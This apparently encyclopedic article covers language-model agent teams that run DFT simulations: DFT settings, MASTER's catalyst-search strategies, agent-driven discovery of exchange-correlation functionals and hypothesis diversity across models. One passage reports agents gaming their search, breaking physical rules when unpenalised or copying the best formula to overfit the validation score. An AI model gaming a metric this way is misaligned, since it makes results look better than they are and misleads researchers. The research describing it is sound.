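# Language-model agent teams that propose hypotheses and run first-principles simulations

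## First-principles simulation and the agents that run it

First-principles simulation predicts the behaviour of a material or molecule from the laws of quantum mechanics, with no parameters fitted to the material under study. Chemists and materials scientists use it to estimate how strongly a molecule sticks to a catalyst, or how far apart the atoms in a crystal sit, often before anyone has made the catalyst or crystal. Most of this work relies on density functional theory (DFT), which computes energies from the density of the electrons. Running DFT well takes judgement, because someone has to choose the approximations, set a dozen numerical parameters, restart the jobs that crash and decide whether to trust the results. Since 2023, research groups have given more and more of that work to language models that can operate software, often several working as a team. Some of these teams of models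 now go from a proposed material to a written conclusion with little human help.

### What DFT computes

The full quantum description of a material is a wavefunction that depends on the positions of all its electrons at once. For N electrons that means 3N coordinates, and no computer can store such an object for more than a handful of electrons. DFT works with the electron density n instead, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the lowest-energy state fixes its energy. A rule that turns a whole function into a single number is a functional, hence the name. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham gave the theory its practical form, which splits the energy of the electrons into four terms:

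E[n] = T[n] + E_ext[n] + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. E_ext is the energy of attraction between electrons and nuclei, and E_H is the energy of the electron cloud's ordinary electrostatic repulsion with itself. A program can compute these three terms to any desired precision. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, covers the rest, mainly the quantum effects that keep electrons apart. An exact formula for it exists in principle, but nobody knows it. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the need to approximate this term as the fundamental limit on how reliably DFT predicts measurable properties.

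Dozens of approximations are in common use. Those that need the least computation are semilocal, meaning they estimate the exchange-correlation energy at each point from the density there and sometimes its gradient. PBE, the usual choice for solids, is semilocal, as is the older LDA, which uses the density alone. Hybrid functionals add an exact treatment of exchange, which makes them far more accurate for molecules but computationally demanding for all systems and mostly impractical for metals. A molecule on a metal surface is therefore hard to model, since semilocal functionals suit the metal and hybrids suit the molecule. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* that the spread between functionals can leave the predicted rate of ammonia synthesis uncertain by a factor of a hundred. For carbon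 monoxide on platinum, the standard semilocal functionals predict the wrong binding site.

Machine learning has started to make functionals more accurate. Skala, the functional that Luise and colleagues trained, has an average error of 2.8 kcal/mol on a standard set of molecular test problems and needs roughly as much computing time as a semilocal functional. According to Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*, Skala already runs in the simulation code CP2K, with several other major codes to follow. Still, 2.8 kcal/mol is about 0.12 electronvolts (eV) per molecule, and some of the questions people use DFT to answer depend on smaller differences.

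A DFT run returns the energy of one arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Most other properties come from comparing the energies of different arrangements. To find the spacing of the atoms in a lithium crystal, one computes the energy at a series of cell sizes within a few percent of a guess, fits a smooth curve to the results and finds the size where the energy is lowest.

### What an expert has to choose

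The functional is only one of the choices, and *AutoDFT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest as an expertise bottleneck.

An early step is to set up the atomic structure. A crystal repeats, so the program needs only one cell and treats copies of it as filling all space. A surface repeats in only two directions, so researchers usually model it as a slab, a few layers of atoms with empty space above, which the program still repeats in all three directions. The slab has to be thick enough to represent a deep piece of metal, and the gap wide enough that neighbouring slabs do not affect each other. Kratzer and Neugebauer (2019), in *The Basics of Electronic Structure Theory for Periodic Systems*, suggest starting from 10 to 15 Å of vacuum (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). They give no rule of thumb for the number of layers, which researchers have to test for each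 property they care about.

Many programs build the electrons' orbitals by adding together plane waves, leaving out those above an energy called the plane-wave cutoff. A higher cutoff captures finer detail but requires more waves. The number of waves grows as the cutoff to the power 3/2, so raising the cutoff from 80 to 95 rydberg (Ry, 13.6 eV each) adds nearly 30 percent.

Each electron state in a crystal has a wavevector k, and the total energy is an integral over all the allowed values of k. Programs replace the integral with a sum over a grid of sample points, called the k-point grid. A coarse grid works badly for metals, because their electron states switch abruptly from full to empty at one particular energy, the Fermi energy. Surfaces can be just as sensitive to the grid. Kratzer and Neugebauer describe a silicon surface on which two arrangements of the top atoms differ in energy by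 5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per pair of atoms, and the calculation needs at least 32 k-points for that difference to converge.

Smearing smooths the sharp drop in occupation at the Fermi energy by allowing nearby states to be partly full, as if the electrons were very hot. A coarser grid then gives a stable answer, but to a slightly different problem. de Miranda Nascimento, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and efficient protocols for high-throughput first-principles materials simulations*, measured this trade-off on 269 crystal structures. With very little smearing, the results from coarse grids are "essentially random". In a metallic sheet of molybdenum disulfide, for example, the force on an atom settled only for grids above about 50 × 50 points. With more smearing, the answer moves smoothly away from the true one. They prefer this smooth error, reasonably, since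 one can estimate and reduce it. Even so, *Automatic generation of input files with optimised k-point meshes for Quantum Espresso* (2025) lists the best choice of cutoff, k-points and smearing for large-scale studies as an open problem.

The program repeats its calculation until the energy changes by less than the self-consistency threshold. It has to repeat because the density determines the forces on the electrons, and the electrons make up the density. It starts from a guessed density, solves for the orbitals, mixes the new density with the old one and solves again. Sometimes charge sloshes back and forth between parts of the cell and the calculation never converges, so someone has to change the mixing and try again.

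For a new material there is no table of correct values, so researchers run convergence tests, repeating a calculation with finer settings until the result stops changing by more than a set amount. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a team of agents, also called DREAMS, that runs DFT on solids. The team ran convergence tests in its study of carbon monoxide on platinum. Its first sweep covered cutoffs from 40 to 80 Ry, but the energy was still changing at the top of that range, so the selection tool returned no recommendation. A second sweep, from 85 to 100 Ry, settled on 95. A later test widened the vacuum from 10 to 18 Å and found every energy within 0.002 eV of the last one, so the team could use the 10 Å gap, which needs the least computation. Convergence tests can't detect a wrong functional or a wrong structure, because a calculation with either one will converge just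 as well.

### Why a comparison needs the same settings throughout

The quantity at stake in the platinum study is the adsorption energy, the energy change when a molecule binds to a surface:

E_ads = E(slab + molecule) − E(slab) − E(molecule)

A negative value means the molecule binds. The three energies come from separate calculations of the surface with the molecule on it, the bare surface, and the molecule alone in a large empty box.

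Carbon monoxide can sit directly on top of a platinum atom or in a hollow between three of them. Subtracting one adsorption energy from the other shows which site is more stable. The energies of the bare slab and the lone molecule appear in both, so they cancel, leaving the difference between two large energies for cells with identical contents. Using PBE, a human expert found the hollow more stable by 108 meV, and the agents of Wang and colleagues found a difference of 107.8 meV.

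The agents' convergence tests used a threshold of 1 meV per atom. The cell holds 24 atoms, so if one of the two energies is off by that full amount and the other has no error, the difference between them is off by 24 meV, nearly a quarter of the 108 meV gap. The error has a proportionally larger effect on how molecules divide between the two sites. At room temperature, ignoring vibrations, a gap of 108 meV puts about 67 molecules in the better site for every one in the other. An error of up to 24 meV in either direction could put that ratio anywhere from 26 to 170.

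In practice the error mostly cancels, because the two cells contain the same atoms and a cutoff that is slightly too low shifts both energies by nearly the same amount. Kratzer and Neugebauer note that people who use plane-wave codes typically rely on this and converge energy differences, since converging the total energies would take an unnecessarily large set of waves. But the errors cancel only if they are the same in both calculations, so both need the same functional, cutoff, k-point density, smearing and description of the atomic cores. If one of these differs, the error it introduces remains in the energy difference. The functional matters most. Using LDA in both calculations triples the gap between the sites, to 0.32 eV, while using LDA in one and PBE in the other would make the energy difference meaningless.

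Keeping the cutoff and k-point grid the same across a comparison takes extra computer time. When the cutoff in the platinum study was raised from 80 to 95 Ry, the agents had to repeat the k-point and slab-thickness tests they had already finished and use the new value for every calculation in the final comparison. The rule also limits how agents can fix a failed run. They can change settings that affect only how a calculation reaches self-consistency, such as how much of the new density to mix in, because these don't change the final energy. But they can't use a denser k-point grid for the failed calculation unless they use it for all the others too.

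### Molecular dynamics and machine-learned potentials

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move over time, whereas the calculations described so far hold them still or move them only to the nearest energy minimum. The program computes the force on every atom, moves each one a tiny step according to Newton's laws, and repeats. The resulting trajectory gives properties that depend on temperature, such as diffusion rates or melting points. One common way to find a melting point is to place solid and liquid side by side in a single cell and look for the temperature at which neither grows. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, put the number of steps in a simulation at thousands or even millions. When each step is a DFT calculation, only small systems and short times are practical.

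Machine-learned potentials, which are fast models trained on DFT results, make long runs possible. They take in the positions and kinds of the atoms and return the energy and forces in under a second, where DFT may take hours. Wood and colleagues trained theirs on about half a billion structures. The newest potentials are accurate for some properties. One of those in *ILMlip* (2026) gives the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 K. *Benchmarking of Fast and Interpretable UF Machine Learning Potentials* (Prakash, Dong and Hennig, 2026) tested a simpler kind, which came within about 6 percent for nickel, copper and lithium but failed to produce a stable model of germanium. Potentials are also getting faster, though the very fast model in *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) has no built-in repulsion at short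 range, so its results may be unphysical when atoms come much closer together than they did in training. *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis* (Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues, 2026) tried eighteen potentials on catalysis problems. Most did well on surface energies and reaction barriers but worse on adsorption, and they often missed the binding site that is most stable in DFT. Rank on general materials benchmarks was a poor predictor of which potentials would do well. Even a potential that reproduced PBE perfectly would still have PBE's errors.

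The rule about matching settings also applies to training data. Some large databases use plain PBE for most materials and PBE+U, which adds an energy correction for certain elements, for others. A potential trained on both learns two incompatible energy scales. In *MLIP Detective* (2026), an automated agent traced strange adsorption energies in one popular potential to this mixture. Peuch and colleagues advise against combining the two in one training set.

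### Agents, and one turn of the loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it calls tools, reads their output and decides what to do next. A tool call is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a request for a platinum slab of a given thickness. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. A DFT program such as VASP or Quantum ESPRESSO does the quantum mechanical calculations, while the language model writes the program's input and reads its output.

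An agent consists of a base model, which is the language model itself, and a scaffold, which is the software around it: prompts, tools, memory, and rules for passing control. A multi-agent system is a scaffold in which several agents with different roles, prompts or tools work on one task. The agents can share a base model, as in DREAMS, where the supervisor and its workers all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's performance. In *El Agente Quntur*, Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in both their own chemistry scaffold and Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 17 quantum-chemistry tasks. Expert graders gave the chemistry scaffold an average of 90.5 points out of 100 and Claude Code 61.7.

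Such a system repeats a cycle of hypothesis, input, run, check and conclusion, with each conclusion leading to the next hypothesis. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a similar cycle into four stages. In the platinum study, for example, the question was the energy difference between the hollow site and the top site. The supervisor agent drew up a plan, a second agent built the slabs and wrote the input files, and a third submitted them to a computing cluster and collected the output. When several runs failed to converge, another agent read their logs and recommended changes. The second agent also found that calculations for the bare slab and the lone molecule were missing, and added both. The first final report failed its check because no test had justified the width of the vacuum. The supervisor added the test, the team recalculated everything,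 and the second report passed, giving the 107.8 meV reported above.

Wang and colleagues posed the first question and the next one, which was how far the answer depended on the functional. Their agents examined both. The agents handled the part of the loop from input to conclusion, and people handled the steps before and after it. Other systems automate more or less of the loop, and there are several competing scales for grading how much.

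### Fixed workflows and the first agents

Researchers automated DFT calculations long before language models existed. Software packages such as AiiDA, FireWorks and Atomate2 run fixed sequences of calculations, track the files and restart failed jobs by rules that an expert wrote in advance. They work at a scale no person could manage by hand. de Miranda Nascimento and colleagues describe projects with tens of thousands of materials and hundreds of thousands of calculations, and their protocols provide sensible k-point and smearing settings for such projects.

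A fixed workflow can fail in cases its author did not foresee. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a slab of nickel. A plan that sets everything at the start may relax the slab as if it were a solid block, leave out nickel's magnetism, and carry both errors into every later step. Their system sets the parameters of each step only after it has the results of the previous one, and after each success an agent decides whether to accept the result, redo the step or change the remaining plan. This makes the loop closed, because each result, rather than a fixed plan, determines the next step. It also makes the system less predictable. Wang and colleagues report that repeated runs of their system follow the same general pattern but differ in the number of steps and in the decisions along the way. A fixed workflow therefore still seems better for treating ten thousand materials alike. The two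 approaches can also be combined. In AutoDFT, plain rules without a language model submit jobs and extract the final values, and a rule-based monitor checks each running job every ten minutes. The monitor calls the language model only occasionally, which saves a lot of money when a single job can run for more than ten hours.

The first well-known agents in chemistry did no first-principles simulation. Coscientist (2023) used a team of language models to plan syntheses, search the literature, read laboratory equipment manuals and control the robots that carried out the reactions. In ChemCrow, from the same year, a language model used a set of chemistry tools to plan and run syntheses and correct its own procedures. El Agente Q (2025) applied the idea to quantum chemistry. With 23 agents and 18 tools, it could find a molecule's stable shape, analyse its vibrations and compute its excited states,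 at what its developers called the level of a university student. Its 2026 successor, El Agente Quntur, has 58 agents and 34 tools and covers a much wider range of calculations, from reaction rates to several kinds of spectroscopy. Like El Agente Q, it starts from a question that the user types in.

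## Proposing hypotheses and choosing the next calculation

Wang and colleagues' agents started from a question chosen by people. In other systems, a person sets only a goal, such as finding a catalyst that binds carbon monoxide with a certain strength, and the agents pick a material to simulate, look at the result and pick another.

The base model usually stays the same during such a search, and only its prompt changes. Software puts the goal, the allowed candidates and the results so far into the prompt, and the model returns a candidate and a reason for it. When the simulation finishes, the software adds the new energy to the prompt and runs the model again. Each choice can therefore rest on chemistry the model learned in training, on the simulation results, or on both. On a familiar problem, training alone may be enough to find a good candidate quickly, so a fast search is weak evidence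 that the agents learn from the calculations.

### MASTER and the 28 metals

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search on a problem small enough to check completely. The system, MASTER, comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Connecticut and has three layers. In the design layer, one or more agents choose a material. The simulation layer turns that choice into a DFT calculation, using its own agents to build the atomic structure. In the review layer, an agent compares the computed energy with the target and either stops the search or sends it back to the design layer. The reviewer's prompt allows it to stop only when the energy is within the target range, so a line of ordinary code could make the same decision.

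The test uses a copper surface with a single atom of another metal (an adatom) on top and a carbon monoxide molecule on the adatom. The adatom can be any of 28 transition metals, from scandium to gold, and the agents must find one that gives an adsorption energy inside a target window. The four windows range from very weak binding (−0.3 to 0 eV) to strong binding (−2.0 to −1.6 eV), and three to five of the metals fall in each. Rothfarb and colleagues repeated the test with a second family of catalysts, in which nitrogen atoms hold the metal in a sheet of carbon.

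Rothfarb and colleagues had computed the energies of all 28 metals beforehand, so during the benchmark each proposal triggered a look-up instead of a new simulation. The agents couldn't see the stored energies and didn't know which functional had produced them. All the agents ran on GPT-5. Each strategy was tested on each window in 100 trials at each of four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Every trial ended with a metal inside the window, so the strategies differed only in how many tries they needed.

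### Four ways to pick a metal

In the simplest strategy, a single agent sees the target and the earlier results and chooses the next metal. It always succeeded in fewer than ten tries, and more reasoning effort generally reduced the number of tries by about one. For the weakest-binding target, the agent at minimal effort nearly always started with silver, which falls just outside the target window, and needed 3.5 tries on average. At high effort, it tried gold, a correct answer, first in about a third of the trials, and the average fell to 2.6.

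In the peer-review strategy, two identical agents each propose a metal, and a third agent, the arbitrator, picks between them. This strategy did no better than the single agent. The proposers agreed in about 60 percent of runs, and when they disagreed, the arbitrator chose each of them about equally often. This is to be expected, since both proposers had the same base model, instructions and results, which made their disagreements mostly random. The arbitrator had no extra knowledge to help it identify the better guess, and it was not allowed to name a third metal.

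Triage-ranking splits the choice into two steps. A coarse selector, instructed to keep the pool diverse, names several promising metals, typically four. A fine selector then ranks them by expected binding strength and picks the one closest to the target. This strategy did best on the copper surface. Most runs succeeded within two or three tries, and at its best the strategy needed 2.14 fewer tries on average than the single agent.

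The last strategy, triage-forms, adds an agent that fills in a form about each candidate before the final choice. Its results fell between those of triage-ranking and the single agent for most windows. With the most useful form, the agent sorted candidates into "safe bet", "moderate risk", "high risk" and "unlikely". Forms that required numbers made the choices worse, including one for the d-band center, the average energy of the metal's d electrons, which chemists use to predict how strongly a surface binds. A language model can apparently tell that gold binds more weakly than osmium but can't give a reliable number for either.

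A single agent with a better prompt gets a good part of the benefit of triage, so the gain doesn't come only from the extra agent. The original single-agent prompt warns against large jumps and never asks the agent to rank all the metals. In a test on the weakest-binding window, Rothfarb and colleagues told a single agent to list and rank every candidate, and its first guess was right more often at every level of effort. Splitting the job between two agents brought a further gain at low and medium effort but little at high effort. Triage-ranking lost its lead on the carbon-based catalysts, where other strategies did as well or better. Rothfarb and colleagues point to the no-free-lunch theorem, which proves that no search method is best on every problem but doesn't help anyone choose a strategy for a new one.

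### What "up to 90 percent" compares

Rothfarb and colleagues report that their agents need up to 90 percent fewer simulations than trial and error. The significance of this reduction depends on how long trial and error takes.

Suppose someone draws metals at random and never repeats one. There are N metals, of which k lie in the window. Put all N in a random order. The k hits divide the N − k misses into k + 1 stretches, one before the first hit, one after the last and the rest in between. On average these stretches are equally long, so the first contains (N − k)/(k + 1) misses. Adding the draw that hits gives

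average draws = (N + 1)/(k + 1)

With 28 metals and three to five hits, that comes to between 4.8 and 7.3 draws. The published energies give these values for each window (chromium and platinum sit exactly on an edge of theirs, to two decimals):

| Target window (eV) | Metals inside it | Average random draws | Most random draws possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.0 | Sc, Y, Au | 7.3 | 26 |
| −0.6 to −0.3 | Ti, Cr, Mn, Cu, Hf | 4.8 | 24 |
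| −1.2 to −0.9 | Fe, Nb, Ta, Pt | 5.8 | 25 |
| −2.0 to −1.6 | Ru, Re, Os, Ir | 5.8 | 25 |

Every search needs at least one try, so even an agent that was always right the first time would save only 86 percent of the draws in the first row and less in the others. A saving of 90 percent therefore can't be a comparison of averages.

The baseline in the study is a curve. It gives the probability that random drawing without replacement has succeeded by the i-th draw:

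P(i) = 1 − C(N − k, i)/C(N, i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Rothfarb and colleagues compare how soon each method reaches 100 percent on this curve, and they report that the single agent is three times faster for the weakest binding and eleven times faster for the strongest. Random drawing reaches 100 percent only when no wrong metals can be left, at draw 26 for the weakest binding and draw 25 for the strongest. Dividing these by three and eleven gives about nine tries and a little over two, which fits the rest of their results, and an eleven-fold speed-up is a saving of about 90 percent. The headline figure therefore seems to compare the agents' slowest trial in a hundred with the worst possible result of random drawing. For the strongest binding, that means drawing all 24 wrong metals before any of the four right ones, which happens once in 20,475 searches.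 Random drawing succeeds in 99 percent of these searches by the nineteenth draw.

The single agent needed an average of 3.5 and 2.6 tries to find the weakest binding, compared with 7.3 for random draws, a saving of 52 to 64 percent. That is still a real gain, particularly since each try requires two DFT calculations. But the study has no baseline that uses chemistry without a language model, and a chemist with a periodic table would probably also need fewer than seven tries.

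### Recall or feedback

The study has two further controls, for chance and for the model's habits of wording. The Monte Carlo agent calls a random-number tool and tests whichever metal the tool picks. The "rogue agent", as Rothfarb and colleagues call it, is a language model told to choose as if rolling dice and to ignore all materials science.

The rogue agent's early picks leaned towards iridium, osmium, rhenium, rhodium and tungsten, so they were not random. Three of those five are correct answers for the strongest binding, and there the rogue agent beat every other strategy, including triage-ranking. For the weakest binding, the same preference led it away from the correct answers, and it did worse than the Monte Carlo agent. Rothfarb and colleagues rightly conclude that a model's unguided preferences can be mistaken for chemical insight. However, their best headline result, an eleven-fold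 speed-up, comes from the strongest-binding target, the only one where the rogue agent, which was told not to think, did better still.

At least the first guess comes from recall, because no results exist yet. Three of the 28 metals fit the weakest-binding window, so a random first guess would be right 11 percent of the time. The single agent at high effort named gold first in about a third of trials. Carbon monoxide on metals is among the most studied problems in surface chemistry, and textbooks cover the weak binding of gold and silver. Scandium and yttrium would also have been correct, but the triage-ranking agents chose mostly among silver, copper, zinc, nickel and gold.

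The later guesses are harder to interpret. Agents often went from silver, which binds slightly too weakly, to gold, which binds a little more strongly. They may have been responding to the result for silver, but an agent working through a remembered list of weak binders would make the same move. Rothfarb and colleagues also counted chemical terms in the agents' stated reasons. Agents at high effort mentioned coordination (the number and arrangement of an atom's neighbours) nearly ten times as often as agents at minimal effort, but stated reasons can't establish what determined the agents' choices.

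A better test is to give the agents false results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) did this with an agent that chose which genes to switch off, in five rounds of 128 genes. One version received the true measurements and the other received the same measurements shuffled among the genes. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 59.4 target genes on one dataset with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another dataset, it found 51.8 with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Shuffling made just as little difference to two small open models, and standard statistical search methods beat them on most of the datasets. These models are now old, and the results may not carry over from genes to catalysts. The newer *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled only part of the feedback in a search on stem cells. Over six pairs of runs, the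 searches with true feedback ended slightly higher and those with shuffled feedback progressed faster early on, but both differences could be due to chance.

Nobody has published the shuffled version of MASTER. Running it would take little computation, since the energies are already in a table, and it would show how much of the reduction in tries comes from the agents reading the results.

### Concept graphs and surrogate models

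MASTER's agents choose from a list that people wrote. Two earlier systems gave the model more freedom. SciAgents, by Alireza Ghafarollahi and Markus Buehler (2025), starts from a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and relations that software extracted from scientific papers. It finds a path between two concepts, and a group of agents turns the path into a research proposal, which another agent criticises. The path leads the model to connect ideas it might not have connected otherwise. SciAgents leaves the testing to others, and no simulation result influences its next proposal.

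In LLMatDesign (2024), as Rothfarb and colleagues describe it, a language model reflects on its previous proposals and refines them using a surrogate, a fast stand-in for DFT similar to a machine-learned potential. Errors in the surrogate can mislead the agent. If the surrogate's predictions are too favorable for one family of materials, each round of reflection will give the agent more reason to stay in that family, and only a DFT calculation or an experiment will reveal the problem.

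### Evolving a better functional

Agents can also search for formulas instead of materials. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite part of the exchange-correlation functional, starting from ωB97M-V, one of the most accurate human-designed functionals for molecules.

Functionals of this type take the known energy of a uniform electron gas and multiply it by a correction factor at each point in space. In ωB97M-V the factor for exchange is

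g = 0.85 + c₁w + c₂u

where w compares the electrons' local kinetic energy with that of the uniform gas, u grows with the density gradient, and c₁ and c₂ are fitted numbers. In a uniform gas w and u are both zero, so g is exactly 0.85, as it should be, because exact exchange supplies the remaining 15 percent. The agents could change this factor and the two like it for correlation, while the rest of the functional stayed fixed.

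In each turn, a planner reads the history of a parent formula and describes a change in words, an executor writes the code, and a summarizer compares the outcome with the plan and records why it worked or failed. Before the summarizer runs, ordinary software fits the new formula's parameters to a training set of chemical data. It then scores the formula by its error on a second set, the validation set, and cuts the score by 10 percent for each physical rule the formula breaks. The formulas evolve in four populations, or islands, which occasionally exchange their best members. Four times out of five, the parent is a random member of the population, which gives mediocre but unusual formulas a chance to develop.

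Earlier results in the search steered later proposals. At turn 18, a planner replaced the factors with fractions whose denominators were free to vary. The error fell, but g for the uniform gas was no longer 0.85. The summarizer traced the failure to the denominator's constant term. At turn 106, a planner in the same line of descent used fractions again, but only for correlation and with a denominator that cannot drop below 1. The validation error fell to 3.81 kcal/mol, from 4.40 at the start. At turn 197, a planner combined this correlation part with an exchange part from another line, and the error fell to 3.65. No formula in the next 200 turns had a lower error, and the turn-197 formula became SAFS26-a.

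This is a more convincing case of learning from results than anything in MASTER, because the agents identified a specific fault and later designs avoided it. Their explanation of the final step is less reliable. The combination worked, but the planner had expected the new exchange part to help because of a term that was supposed to depend on electron spin. Duston and colleagues later found that, because of an oversight, the term did not depend on spin.

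Duston and colleagues report that SAFS26-a improves on ωB97M-V by about 9 percent. That figure combines the validation set, which guided the search, with the test set, which the search never used. On the test set alone, the error falls from 3.64 to 3.41 kcal/mol, or about 6 percent. GAS22, a 2022 functional found by an evolutionary search without a language model, has a lower error, 3.19 kcal/mol, on the same data and far fewer parameters than SAFS26-a's 50.

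Other runs in the study show how easily such a search goes wrong. Without penalties for breaking the four physical rules, every top-scoring formula broke at least three of them. One contained a physically meaningless term that improved the fit but changed the energy when the labels "spin up" and "spin down" were swapped. In another run, Duston and colleagues used a single population and mostly chose its best formulas as parents. The agents began to copy the current best formula, freeze its parameters and add a tiny correction. One result had 61 frozen parameters and 4 free ones. Its validation error, 3.64, was the lowest in the study, but its test error, 4.09, was worse than that of the functional the search had started from.

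*Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) supplies the missing comparison with a search that uses no language model. Two teams of agents, one on Opus 5.5 and one on GPT-6 Astra, had about 400 fits each, as did an evolutionary program that started from GAS22. The program never improved on GAS22's validation error of 3.46 kcal/mol, while the agent teams reached 3.33 and 3.36. These errors aren't directly comparable with those above because the data were divided slightly differently.

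However, the agents' best formulas all use the electron density directly, which the program could not do. It could use only quantities that stay the same when a molecule is uniformly stretched or shrunk. The agents' prompt listed density-dependent terms among its example directions. Without such a term, the best formula's parent scored 3.48, no better than GAS22. So the agents' advantage came from an idea that people had suggested to them, although the agents ran careful controls to find out where in the formula it belonged.

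GAS22 again scored best on the test set, with 3.60 against 3.82 and 3.90. GAS22 came from a search of more than 29,000 formulas, so the agents got fairly close with very few attempts. Their best functional, O159, was also tested on electron densities it produced itself, which has not been done for SAFS26-a. This test matters because both searches scored formulas on densities from ωB97M-V, and a functional can do worse on its own densities. O159 kept its lead of about 12 percent over ωB97M-V on the test set. On 36 further datasets it was level with ωB97M-V and better than GAS22.

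### Twelve models with similar ideas

Duston and colleagues needed islands and random parents to stop a single base model from repeating its proposals. An obvious alternative is to use several different models. In an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues tested how much variety that would add (*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

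Bisht and colleagues gave 102 papers, about half on AI for materials and half on biology, to twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read each paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it, ten separate times. For comparison, the models also had to work out the original hypothesis from a summary of the experiments, a task with a right answer on which they should agree. The two tasks produced 24,480 hypotheses. Another model converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical.

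For new hypotheses about the materials papers, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for two answers from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers scored 0.39, so the measure does separate topics. Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contains. Ten answers from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and one answer from each of ten models contained 3.6. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers contained only 6.5. Results for the biology papers were similar, with 2.6 distinct ideas from one model and 3.1 from ten.

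These numbers probably overstate the problem. The models were prompted for a hypothesis based on a gap or open question in the paper, and most papers include only a few. There was no human comparison, and ten researchers given the same paper and instructions might also propose similar hypotheses. The measure captures similarity of subject better than similarity of claim, so two hypotheses that predict opposite effects could score as near-duplicates. The models worked in a single step with no tools or results, and some were small, such as GPT-5 Nano. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus, but they did not compare models before and after that training, so the cause has not been established.

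Even so, the result matches MASTER's peer review. Copies of one model with the same prompt and the same information contribute few extra ideas, and a critic can only choose among the ideas already proposed. Switching some of the copies to another company's model helps a little. Giving the agents different starting points or different evidence seems more promising, and it doesn't require a second model.

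In *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning*, Choi and Jung (2026) present HiMatGen, a system of 100 agents that all run on GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents are divided among ten scientific fields, such as synthesis and crystal defects. Each field has a representative that can build and evaluate crystal structures, and the representatives pass their results back to the other agents for corrections and new designs. Across six sets of chemical elements, HiMatGen found an average of 8.0 new crystals that passed a stability test. A single agent on the same model found 2.5, and one on the much stronger GPT-6 Astra found 4.8. When 100 agents made proposals independently and one agent developed them, the average was 1.7.

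That last comparison also changes the number of agents building structures, from one in the alternative to ten in HiMatGen. Much of HiMatGen's gain also comes from proposing more candidates. About 22 percent of its candidates passed, against 71 percent for the single agent on the same model, which proposed far fewer. The stability results come from a machine-learned potential, and each method was run once per set of elements. In a separate task, HiMatGen found 17 lead-free crystals with a suitable band gap, the property that determines which light a material absorbs. The 17 crystals share eight chemical compositions, and the model that predicted the gap uses only composition as input, so they represent at most eight independent predictions.

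## Setting up, running and repairing calculations

When MASTER's design agents choose silver, they pass on little more than a sentence, "place a CO molecule on an Ag adatom supported on Cu(100)". Cu(100) is a copper crystal cut along a cube face. A DFT program can't run from that sentence because it needs the coordinates of every atom and a full set of numerical settings.

### Building the atomic structure

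Each metal needs its own newly built structure, even if the functional and the k-point grid stay the same. MASTER divides this job among three agents. The first writes a short program that produces a file of coordinates, using ASE, a Python library with functions for cutting surfaces and placing atoms on them. The second examines this file and pictures of the structure from several angles, then fills in a form written by human experts that covers the most common faults in surface models. The third reads the form and either approves the structure or returns it to the first agent with a note on what to fix.

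In one run with osmium, the first structure had two layers of copper instead of the requested six. The second had six layers, but the carbon monoxide was upside down, with its oxygen atom facing the metal. The third was correct. A DFT program would probably have run on either wrong structure without reporting an error.

Rothfarb and colleagues had the agents build 18 structures ten times each, and human experts accepted 97.2 percent of the 180 results. The agents succeeded on the first attempt in 47.8 percent of runs, on the second in 43.3 percent and on the third in 6.1 percent. The feedback matters a great deal, because 83 percent of the runs that failed at first were right after one correction.

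The 97.2 percent result has two limitations. The experts judged the structures using the same form as the agents, so both could miss any fault the form didn't cover. The prompts also steer the agents towards this kind of surface, and other kinds of structure would need their own examples.

### Trading accuracy against computing time

The next decision is how fine to make the numerical settings. Doubling a k-point grid in all three directions multiplies the number of points by eight and the computing time by roughly as much, which is a waste if the energy had already converged. *TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a search for the settings that reach a required accuracy in the least time.

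TritonDFT runs Quantum ESPRESSO. A planner agent splits the request into steps, each corresponding to one of the package's programs. For each step, the language model proposes settings, estimates how accurate the result will be and how long the calculation will take, compares these estimates with what the user wants, and revises its proposal. It can look up structures in public databases and recall settings that worked for similar materials. However, it only estimates the error, and measuring it with a convergence test would require many extra runs.

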